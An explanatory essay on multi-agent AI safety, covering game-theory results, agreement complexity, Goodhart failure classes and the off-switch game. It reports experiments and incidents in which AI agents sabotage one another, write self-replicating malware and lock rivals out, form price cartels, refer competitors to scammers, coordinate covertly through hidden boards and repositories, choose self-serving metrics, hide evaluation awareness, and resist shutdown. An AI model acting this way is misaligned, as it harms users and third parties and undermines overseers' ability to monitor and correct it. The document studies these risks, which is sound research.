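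Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, examine how general this effect is. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Their players minimise (1 − α) times their own cost plus α times everybody's, so α is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a fully altruistic one. In games where players choose routes and the delay on each road grows linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy can reach

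(5 + 4α)/(2 + α),

which rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for fully altruistic ones. A player who cares about everybody puts up with a poor route if changing it would delay others, so more arrangements count as equilibria, including some bad ones. Some of the new equilibria are good, though. The corresponding limit for the best equilibrium, 2/(1 + α), falls from 2 to 1, which means that fully altruistic players always have an ideal equilibrium available.

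These figures describe the worst game of each kind, so altruism may well help in a typical one. It also helps across some classes of games. If each player uses just one road and all players choose from the same roads, the limit for the worst equilibrium in which nobody randomises falls from 4/3 to 1 as altruism rises. According to *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013), earlier research found that altruism also lowers the price of anarchy when there are infinitely many players and each adds a negligible amount of traffic.

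## Experiments with agents given competing goals

The theorems about delegation games show what can happen when agents serve different people, but not what language models do then. Researchers have begun to test this by putting several agents in one environment and giving each its own task. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the possible failures into three types, according to whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

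| Failure | Agents' objectives | Do we want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two surveyors never go to the richest site together |
| Conflict | Different, but partly compatible | Yes | Two shopping assistants both flood the shoe shop |
| Collusion | The same or different | No | Two firms' agents form a cartel |

"Conflict" here covers any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal for the agents, even without hostility. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating, because agents that want exactly the same thing have no reason to mislead one another. They don't expect conflict and collusion to decline automatically in the same way. A more capable agent may be better at getting its way or at keeping a cartel together.

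### When the agents want the same thing

Hammond and colleagues produced a simple case of miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5. They trained one on US driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Either rule works if everybody follows it. GPT-3.5 is out of date, but a better model would have the same problem if it had no time to find out which rule the other driver was using.

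More communication doesn't always help. In August 2026 Anthropic published a set of experiments on groups of Claude agents, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. In one, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while individual members held the decisive facts. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the right option in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. Committees of people make the same mistake. The result partly supports the expectation that miscoordination will fade as models improve, since the strongest model did far better than the rest, but even its groups did worse than a single agent with all the facts.

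### Three agents and one program

In its experiment on conflict, Anthropic told three copies of a model to move the back end of the same application, the part that runs on a server, from Python to another programming language. One copy's user wanted Rust, another's wanted Go and the third's wanted TypeScript. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the back end was on a fourth machine that all three could change. The agents did not know about one another at the start, and nobody had set up a way for them to talk. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

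Each instruction was harmless alone, but no result could satisfy more than one of the three users. Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Their methods became more aggressive and came to include self-replicating malware. One copy of Mythos Preview considered locking the others out. It noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but it also worried that an endless fight would make the system unusable.

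Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In some, one agent settled the matter by force, usually by locking the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, which Anthropic calls passivity. A truce required all three agents to agree on how to end the dispute. Some episodes never reached a settlement. The models differed greatly. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary, points out that Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, ahead of some more capable models.

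| Model | How its episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all |
| Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, some by force first and then by truce |
| Sonnet 5 | Second-highest share of truces |
| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, some of them after force |

All the models had the same three tasks, so the tasks cannot explain these differences. The tasks guaranteed that at least two users would be disappointed, however well the agents behaved, but whether the agents also sabotaged one another depended on the model. Much of the sabotage seems to have come from agents misreading one another's intentions. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents worked out that the others were following different instructions and were not hostile. They then apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a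 human to step in. A copy of Opus 4.8 that had hidden one of its own programs wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity." Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated the most because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

Misreading probably doesn't explain all of the conflict. An agent that cares only about finishing its own migration has a reason to lock out a rival even if it knows the rival is innocent. In a separate assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity suggests it is aware of crossing a line when it does. Mythos 5's 98% includes episodes in which it first locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce, so the figure reflects how its disputes ended more than how it behaved during them. Anthropic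 reported no runs in which all three agents had the same target language, which would have shown how often agents fight through misunderstanding alone.

### Truces that failed the users

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to measure how well the application performed in each language and keep the best version. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win, then proposed the test as a fair way to settle the conflict, reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

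*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded. Two users had to lose whatever happened, so the objection must be to who decided and how. A company might want TypeScript because its programmers already know the language, which a performance test does not measure. The agents settled their users' disagreement by a proxy that none of the users had chosen, and one agent picked that proxy partly because it favoured the agent's own side.

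The contest may even count as a success under Hammond and colleagues' definition. The Rust user got everything, and no other result would have helped either of the other users without hurting the Rust user. But the definition covers only whether the agents, or the people they represent, could have done better together, not whether the agents had any authority to give up a user's claim. The agents that stopped and asked for a person left that decision to someone who might have had the authority to make it.

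### Trusting too much

The agents in the migration experiment were too suspicious, but Claude models can also be too trusting. Anthropic had a model make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the model, but the reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict an honest scout. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

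Training agents to be more suspicious in general would help the listener but hurt the four agents in the voting experiment, who needed to believe one member with new facts against an apparent consensus. Anthropic notes that institutions help people manage this trade-off. Courts, for instance, discount the testimony of someone with an interest in the case but still protect a lone witness. An agent that meets a stranger online usually has no record of the stranger's past behaviour and no court to appeal to.

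### A queue that everybody flooded

In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to communicate. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

If asking more often gets more jobs through, the agents face the same incentives as the assistants in the shoe release. Their objectives are then enough to explain the result, even if every agent understands the others perfectly. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends limiting how often each agent may ask. That would change the incentives, while helping the agents understand each other better would not.

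Earlier models also struggled to manage shared resources. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a benchmark in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models fish from a shared lake, graze a common pasture or limit pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. These results are from 2024, so current models may do better.

### Competing for an audience

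Competing sellers and politicians can harm the public even if they never interfere with one another. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 readers with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the message most readers chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' reasons. Finally, GPT-4o checked messages about new items for false or harmful content. The table shows the text feedback results. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against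 itself.

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

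El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but in one sales pitch the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. In one post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Across both training methods, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which won more contests and contained fewer false claims.

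The increases look larger in the abstract because it gives relative changes. For example, it reports a rise in disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts as a 188.6% increase. For sales and elections, it also pairs gains and harms that come from different models or training methods. The false claims may not have won the contests, since Qwen made them in 40% more of its sales pitches after training but sold hardly any better. Still, the gain in persuasiveness also appeared with human readers. When El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, the participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

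A single system can have the same basic fault. The training rewarded readers' approval regardless of truth, and no rival adapted during it, so a seller with no rivals could train a model the same way and get the same false claims. Competition matters because it gives sellers a reason to do such training and makes it hard to stop. Suppose two shops use Llama to write their pitches. If only one trains its model, it wins about 56% of the contests. If both do, each should win half, as before, but their customers read more false claims. Either shop would then lose sales if it alone went back to the untrained model.

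### Sellers that agreed on prices

Anthropic's pricing game tested for the opposite problem, agents that cooperate when they should compete. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which they bought wholesale for 10, and each had the objective of maximising its own profit. If the game lasted only one round, economists would expect a price close to 10, because a seller can take all the customers by charging slightly less than the others.

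Repeating the game can remove the incentive to undercut rivals. Suppose three sellers charge 15 and share 300 customers equally, each earning 500 a round. A seller that charges 14.99 takes all 300 customers and earns 1,497. But if its rivals respond by cutting their prices to 10 for good, the seller gains 997 once and loses 500 in every later round, so the price cut is worth it only if the game is nearly over.

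When the agents had a private channel, one of them wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic also calls this collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence than an agreement, however, because competing sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price, and Anthropic does not report how far above 10 the price settled.

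In the private-channel experiment, the agents understood one another and each did what its objective required, so the result did not depend on a mistake. It harmed the customers because no agent's objective included their interests. The same happens when two firms' agents maximise their owners' combined profit.

Software has probably raised prices in at least one real market. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with at least one competitor, and by 28% at those with exactly one. The algorithms were much simpler than language models, and they could have raised margins without anyone programming them to collude.

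### Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. According to a test report quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, Opus 4.6 began by recruiting all three competitors into a cartel that set prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Agents often ask one another for help, and earlier models tended to give it. When competitors asked Opus 4.6 for good suppliers, it sent them the contact details of scammers.

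Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that, as of August 2026, Claude models in the Arena had lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. It left this training out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

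Opus 4.8 still had to make money, and a cartel would presumably still have been profitable. A profit objective therefore makes collusion attractive, but a model's other training can determine whether it colludes. This is encouraging for developers, although the comparison was not a controlled experiment, since two versions of a model differ in many ways. Developers also face a difficult choice, because the training had a sensible purpose. An agent that cannot stand up to hostile agents is easy to exploit.

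Groups of agents also cooperated without permission outside simulations in 2026. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents shared methods on a hidden message board. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across runs through public code repositories. Anderson warns that many details of the OpenAI case are still unclear, and notes that the company had deliberately turned off its monitoring for the tests involved.

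### Identical models acting alike

Agents built on the same model often make the same choice even when they have many options. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program.

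These coincidences are harmless, but agents can also make the same mistake together. If each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of making a serious error, an average of 1.5 will err, whether or not they act alike. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least half err at once is far below one in a billion, but if they always act alike, there is a 5% chance that all 30 do. A system that can replace one or two failed agents may collapse if it loses all of them.

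Acting alike could in principle help agents cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, about two very similar players in a prisoner's dilemma. If Ana's and Ben's assistants are sure to make the same choice, each might decide to queue, because both buyers do better when both assistants queue than when both flood. Not everyone accepts this argument, because one assistant's choice does not cause the other's. In Anthropic's version, where the agents played repeatedly and could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards.

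It is hard to tell how much this similarity contributed to the other results. In the queue, the objectives gave any agent a reason to ask too often, but identical agents may have found the same way to do it at the same time. In the pricing game without messages, sellers built on one model might match prices because they reason alike, without intending to keep prices high. Running the same experiments with models from different developers would help separate these explanations. If mixed groups agreed on minimum prices just as quickly, the profit objective would be the more likely cause.

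### How closely the set-ups resemble real use

For the migration experiment, Anthropic had to give the agents incompatible tasks and enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that these conditions seldom occur together in normal use, so the experiment shows how a conflict may develop but not how often one will start. Anthropic says something it saw in real deployment inspired the design, but doesn't describe it. Incompatible instructions alone seem quite likely in a large company, where two departments may send agents to work on the same code without telling each other. Restricting the agents' access would stop them from locking one another out, but somebody would still have to choose the language.

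Nobody was available to answer the agents during those four hours either. Several of the truces ended with the agents asking for a person to decide, and in an office someone might have settled the dispute in minutes. But companies use agents partly so that people don't have to watch them, and an agent working overnight may wait as long for an answer as these did.

All the agents in Anthropic's experiments were Claude models. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. This variation should make them less likely to all fail at once, but it could make misunderstandings more common, since an agent may predict a copy of itself more easily than a different agent.

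Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was often aware of being evaluated and did not always mention this in its reasoning. An agent that suspects a test might behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it believes nothing in the simulation is real.

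## How the difficulty grows with the number of agents and objectives

Anthropic's experiments put 3 to 30 agents together, but a company can run thousands, each with its own instructions. How fast problems get worse as the number of agents and objectives grows depends on what we count. By one published measure, adding agents can even reduce conflict.

### Combinations to check

A list of n objectives contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more.

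| Objectives | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 1.1 quadrillion |

The 405 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec can form a 122-digit number of groups. Checking only pairs can miss a conflict, as it did with the three order-handling rules, so checking every group may seem necessary.

Ten objectives can be checked for conflicts without testing every group of them separately, because an action that meets all ten also meets any smaller group. In a given situation, finding one such action rules out every conflict. The number of situations is the larger burden. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the water is high and whether there is methane, produce 1,024 of them. The number of groups matters mainly when no action meets all ten objectives and somebody wants to know which ones conflict.

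That search is smaller when the objectives divide into independent sets. If ten objectives fall into two sets of five that share no resources and never apply to the same decision, objectives in different sets can't conflict, and only 52 groups remain to be checked. If they fall into five separate pairs, only five groups remain. If the sets share a budget or deadline, objectives in different sets can conflict again.

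The same shortcut doesn't work for agents. A test of ten agents running together does not show how four of them will behave when the other six are switched off. Ten sellers may compete even if two of them would collude on their own. In Germany, pricing software raised petrol margins most at stations with exactly one competitor. If any combination of ten different agents might run together, a careful tester has 1,013 groups of two or more to check. If the ten are interchangeable copies with the same instructions, only the size of the group matters, so there are nine cases to check.

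### How much agents have to say before they agree

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) measures difficulty by how much a group of people and AI systems must communicate before they agree. The revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), keeps the main upper bound and gives several lower bounds.

The model has N agents, some of them human, and M objectives. Objective j gives each possible state of the world a score fⱼ between 0 and 1, and there are at most D states. Each agent has a prior, meaning its beliefs before it sees any evidence, and private information that rules out some of the states. The agents agree when

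Pr(|Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

for every pair of agents i and k and every objective j. Here Eᵢ[fⱼ] is the score that agent i expects. In words, any two agents' expected scores must differ by at most ε, except with a probability below δ. Suppose the score is 1 if Ana's shoes fit and 0 if they don't, and ε is 0.1. If her assistant puts the chance of a fit at 80% and the shop's assistant puts it at 74%, they agree. If the shop's assistant puts it at 60%, they have to keep talking.

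To talk, an agent announces the score it expects, and the others rule out any state in which it would have announced something else. In the main model the agents reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and never lie. Nayebi proves that they then agree after at most

O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²))

messages, where O means "up to a constant factor". The bound stays the same if agents can only say "high", "medium" or "low".

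The first term covers the time the agents need to reach a common prior. Each useful message lets some agent rule out more states. This can happen fewer than D times per agent, so N agents need fewer than ND useful messages. Up to about N messages may pass between one useful message and the next, so the total is up to about N²D messages for each objective.

The second term covers the conversation after that, and builds on a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In the worst arrangement, a ring in which news must pass through everybody, any given pair agrees within about N³/(δε)² messages. Nayebi then makes the permitted chance of failure N² times smaller, so that all pairs agree at once. The formula squares that chance, so this multiplies the number of messages by N⁴ and raises the N³ to N⁷. Dividing the same chance among M objectives turns M into M³.

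There is also a lower bound. For some objectives and priors, every possible method of communicating needs at least

Ω(MN² log(1/ε))

bits, where Ω means "at least this much, up to a constant factor". The table shows what happens to each expression when a group grows from 2 agents to 10, with 3 objectives, 1,000 states, ε and δ at 0.1, and the unknown constants set to 1.

| Expression | 2 agents | 10 agents | Growth |
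|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, first term (messages) | 12,000 | 300,000 | 25 times |
| Upper bound, second term (messages) | 35 million | 2.7 trillion | 78,125 times |
| Lower bound (bits) | 40 | 1,000 | 25 times |

The figures in the trillions are upper bounds, so they don't prove difficulty on their own. The true values could be much lower. Much of the growth in the second term comes from pessimistic assumptions. If the agents communicated through one central hub instead of a ring, N⁷ would become N⁵, and going from 2 agents to 10 would multiply the term by 3,125. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) gives a much more optimistic result. It shows that two agents with a common prior can agree with high probability after exchanging about 1/ε² bits, or 100 when ε is 0.1, regardless of how much each of them knows.

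Only a lower bound can show that agreement is hard, and Nayebi's lower bound on the communication required is small for any list of objectives that a person could write. With 100 objectives, 10 agents and ε = 0.01, it is about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes. Raising the number of objectives to a million brings it to about 83 megabytes, the size of a short video. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable" requires an astronomically large number of objectives, such as one for every possible state of the world. A world described by a hundred yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states. But few people have a separate, unrelated value for each state. A dislike of broken vases, for example, applies to a great many of them.

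The N² in the lower bound may also be too high. The proof counts communication separately for each pair of agents, but one message can serve many pairs. If nine agents send their information to a tenth, which works out the answer and sends it back to each of them, 18 messages are enough for all 45 pairs.

Nayebi gets a larger lower bound by restricting how the agents talk. If each bit can shift beliefs only by a limited factor, and the agents build their common prior in a particular way, they need at least

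Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)))

bits, where ν measures how far apart their priors are. This bound contains D, which can be enormous. Nayebi defends the restriction on the grounds that real agents usually change their minds gradually, which seems fair for the ratings and comparisons that reviewers give a reward model. It seems less fair for a sentence like "I take size 39". An agent that could simply state everything it knew about those hundred facts would need at most a hundred bits, not 10³⁰.

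### Agents with limited computing power

Real agents can't reason perfectly, so Nayebi also studies agents that estimate one another's beliefs by sampling and whose messages contain some noise. They still agree eventually, but the bound on their running time becomes exponential. The bound contains a number of at least 40/ε raised to two powers, one slightly larger than N²D and the other equal to 9M²N⁷/(δε)². Going from 2 agents to 10 multiplies the second exponent by 78,125.

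Nayebi calculates the bound for two agents with one objective, a common prior, and ε and δ at one half, where the agents must also imitate perfect reasoners closely enough to pass a statistical test. It has about 19 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the universe has about 80. But with ε at one half, estimates of 30% and 80% count as agreement, and two people can usually get that close in a sentence or two. The figure is another upper bound for one particular method, so it shows only that this method's guarantee is very weak.

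A separate lower bound is more worrying. Suppose two agents' beliefs differ only about an event with a probability of roughly one in a million. An agent that learns about the other's beliefs by random sampling will need about a million samples to notice the difference. Nayebi makes the event exponentially rarer as D grows, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially too, and concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". The proof shows only that sampling can miss rare states. For hacking to occur, the objective must also be wrong in such a state and the agent must steer towards it, although Goodhart's law suggests that a strong optimiser often will.

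This result needs only one objective and two agents, so the difficulty comes from the size of the world, not the number of agents or objectives. Agents can also learn about rare events in ways other than sampling. For example, an engineer can add methane to the pump controller's instructions in one line, but only if someone has thought of it.

### From agreement to alignment

Agents can agree in Nayebi's sense and still reach a bad result. All the agents in the model use the same scores fⱼ and differ only in their beliefs about the world. In the shoe release, Ana's and Ben's assistants could agree exactly on how much each buyer would gain from queuing or flooding, and both would still flood.

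Agents can also agree and be wrong. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin, look only at their own, and estimate the chance that the two coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, although their combined information would make them certain. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) proves that agreement does bring accuracy when the agents' pieces of information are, roughly, substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to somebody who already has the other. The coins don't meet this condition, because seeing one helps predict a match only if you have also seen the other.

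Some disagreements may never end. Nayebi's proof relies on the claim that agents who still disagree will eventually surprise one another, and this doesn't seem to hold for every pair of priors. Suppose one agent's prior for a claim is 30% and another's is 70%, neither has private evidence, and each knows all this about the other. They then learn nothing by telling each other their probabilities. Moral disagreements are often like this, because both sides have known each other's position for years.

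This much agreement is not always necessary. A developer may need nine AI agents to agree with the person they serve but not with one another, which leaves 9 pairs that must agree instead of 45. Agreeing on what to do can also be easier than agreeing on how good it is. Suppose Ana expects a score of 0.7 from one pair of shoes and 0.5 from another, while her assistant expects 0.9 and 0.4. If ε is 0.1, they formally disagree because their scores for the first pair differ by 0.2, but both would buy that pair. Nayebi points out that the framework can cover such cases by scoring whether an action is the best one.

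Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard even for perfect reasoners who never lie, it can only be harder for real agents. This holds when both groups face the same problem. But the lower bounds come from objectives and priors chosen to make agreement as hard as possible, so they are weak evidence of how hard it is on ordinary problems. Two language models trained on much the same text may start with similar priors, and most of their tasks don't require finding something rare among many possibilities.

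Nayebi concludes that alignment is tractable in principle if developers limit objectives and exploit structure, a milder conclusion than the word "intractable" suggests. The first version of the paper treats the problem as easier when the world splits into parts that can be handled separately. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce over a million states, but if they split into ten independent pairs, there are only 40 states to consider, four for each pair. The 2026 version recommends concentrating on the states where mistakes are dangerous, and in a June 2026 talk, Nayebi advised developers to "pick small objective sets to align over".

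A short list is easier to agree on, whatever the true exponents are, but it leaves out more values, and an optimiser tends to sacrifice whatever its objective omits. Using a short list is therefore safest when the list limits what an agent may do, and riskier when the agent maximises the few things on it.

### How other agents spoil a proxy

A proxy may work well for years and then fail because other agents have started optimising too. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) extends Goodhart's law to such cases and sorts them into five classes.

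| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not expect | Two pricing programs on Amazon raise an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars |
| Coordination failure | Agents clash although their goals are compatible | Scientists who would all benefit from one another's work spend their time competing for the same grants |
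| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent seeks out cases where an agent's model of the world is wrong | A trader buys shares to set off other traders' programs and profits from the price change |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | A seller posts false reviews to deceive a rating system |
| Goal co-option | An opponent alters the agent's reward, data or output directly | An attacker changes some of the labels in a classifier's training data and its accuracy collapses |

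The Amazon case needed only two very simple programs. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 30% more. Each rule is reasonable if the rival's price doesn't change, but together they raise the price by about 29% a round, so a $50 book costs roughly $15 million after 50 rounds. Neither seller gains, because nobody buys a book at that price.

Accidental steering can also depend on how many agents there are. Suppose a lake's fish stock can recover from a total catch of up to 100 tonnes a year, and ten villages each catch 8 tonnes. A bigger catch has always made a village better off, so catch is a good proxy for its prosperity. If one village raises its catch to 11 tonnes, the total is 83 and the proxy still works. If all ten do so, the total is 110 and the stock collapses. No village has changed its objective, and testing any one village would have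 revealed nothing wrong. Agents built on the same model may be especially likely to cross such a threshold, because they tend to make the same move at the same time. Similarly, in the joint grant application, slight carelessness in both halves lost nearly everything.

The three hostile classes need only one opponent. Adding agents matters there mainly because it gives an opponent more chances to appear.

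Manheim argues that no agent can avoid these failures completely, because its model of the others is always simpler than they are. In Texas Hold'em, each extra player multiplies the number of possible deals by roughly a thousand. Betting adds far more possibilities, since a player has to consider what the others' bets reveal and whether they are bluffing. Even with limited betting, a two-player game has about as many possibilities as a four-player game without betting. But poker programs play very well without a complete model, so an imperfect model does not make disaster inevitable. In 2019 Manheim described the failures seen by then as minimally disruptive, but expected worse from more sophisticated agents.

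Having an agent settle for a good enough result, instead of the best one, works less well with many agents than with a single optimiser. Such an agent is less likely to push its own proxy too far or to exploit others, but Manheim notes that opponents can still exploit it. Restraint by one village doesn't save the lake either, because if nine villages catch 11 tonnes each and the tenth stays at 8, the total is still 107.

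### A score for conflict in a population

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability that two randomly chosen agents, human or AI, have incompatible goals in one problem area, such as grocery shopping. Two agents can be aligned in one area and misaligned in another. To account for how much the agents care, the paper multiplies the conflict between each pair's goals, c, by √(w₁w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights the two agents give to the area. The misalignment score is the average of these products over all pairs.

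In the simulations, the misalignment score levels off as the population grows. If each agent holds one of k mutually exclusive goals at random, the score approaches (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two goals and 0.8 for five. The population becomes more misaligned with more goals, but not with more agents holding the same mix of goals. The number of conflicting pairs still rises as agents are added. When ten agents split evenly between two exclusive goals, 25 of the 45 pairs conflict, and with a hundred agents, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs do.

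Kierans and colleagues consider a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price, which fits the other two's goals fairly well, so the conflict score is only 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the retailer wants to clear its stock, and the recommender maximises the value of the basket. Here they set the conflict at 0.5 between customer and retailer, 0.9 between customer and recommender, and 0.3 between retailer and recommender. After weighting, these become 0.32, 0.70 and 0.25, which average 0.42. The values are illustrative, not measured.

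Their formula also gives the household score for larger populations:

| Population | Conflicting pairs | All pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, retailer and recommender | 3 | 3 | 0.42 |
| The same, plus an identical customer | 5 | 6 | 0.38 |
| The same three, plus an agent with no goal in this area | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| Ten identical customers, retailer and recommender | 21 | 66 | 0.16 |

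An agent with no goal in the area, such as a robot that only delivers parcels, adds no conflict. An identical customer adds two conflicting pairs but still lowers the score, because the two customers don't conflict with each other. The score is therefore a poor guide to total harm. With ten customers, it is less than half what it was with one, even though the recommender now pushes ten people into purchases they regret.

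The score is also computed only from pairs of goals. If three agents each insist on a different one of the order-handling rules, and any two of those rules can be followed together but all three cannot, the score is still zero.

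## Whether human correction and bargaining between agents can make up for flawed objectives

Human correction or bargaining between agents might let developers manage without perfect objectives. A flawed objective does much less damage if somebody can stop the system in time, and agents serving people who want different things could perhaps negotiate for them, as lawyers do for their clients. The case for human correction rests on a mathematical model, and the case for bargaining comes mostly from a debate among researchers that began in 2021.

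### An agent with a reason to ask

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, which models when an agent would let a person stop it. Suppose Ana's assistant has found a pair of shoes and can buy them at once, ask her first, or drop the purchase. Its only aim is to get Ana what she wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It thinks there is a 60% chance the shoes are worth 10 to her and a 40% chance they are worth −5. Buying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, and dropping the purchase is worth 0. If Ana always answers correctly, she approves the good purchase and blocks the bad one, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The assistant therefore asks without being forced to, because asking has the highest expected value.

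An agent is corrigible if it is willing to let people stop or correct it. In this game, that means it does at least as well by waiting for approval as by acting or switching itself off.

Real people make mistakes. The model uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a person approves an action worth u with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1) and a larger β means more mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the agent waits exactly when

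|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ = 2 and β = 1, the limit is 2. An agent that expects the action to be worth 1.5 waits for approval. If it expects 2.5, it acts without approval, and if it expects −2.5, it drops the action without asking. Doubling the agent's uncertainty to σ = 4 raises the limit to 8, while doubling β instead lowers it from 2 to 1.

At the limit, the person's mistakes lose as much value as their corrections preserve. With β = 1, a person is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to block an action worth −1 as one worth 1. If the agent thinks a value of 1 is also e times as likely as a value of −1, the expected loss from blocked good actions exactly equals the expected gain from blocked bad ones. In general, the person is e^(u/β) times as likely to block an action worth −u as one worth u, and the agent thinks u is e^(2μu/σ²) times as likely as −u. The two factors are equal for every u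 when μ = σ²/(2β).

The formula offers little protection when an agent is confident but wrong. At σ = 0.5 and β = 1, the limit is only 0.125, so an agent that is nearly sure of what people want hardly ever asks. Training on millions of comparisons could make an agent this confident, even if the comparisons reward answers that are persuasive but false.

The game also assumes that the agent gains exactly what the person gains. A coding agent that cares only about passing tests has no such reason to ask. Agrawal and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models resisted shutdown to finish a task, sometimes despite explicit instructions to allow it. Developers who rely on correction can leave most of a person's values out of the objective, but they still have to make the agent care about what that person wants and stay uncertain about what that is.

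### Two agents and one manager

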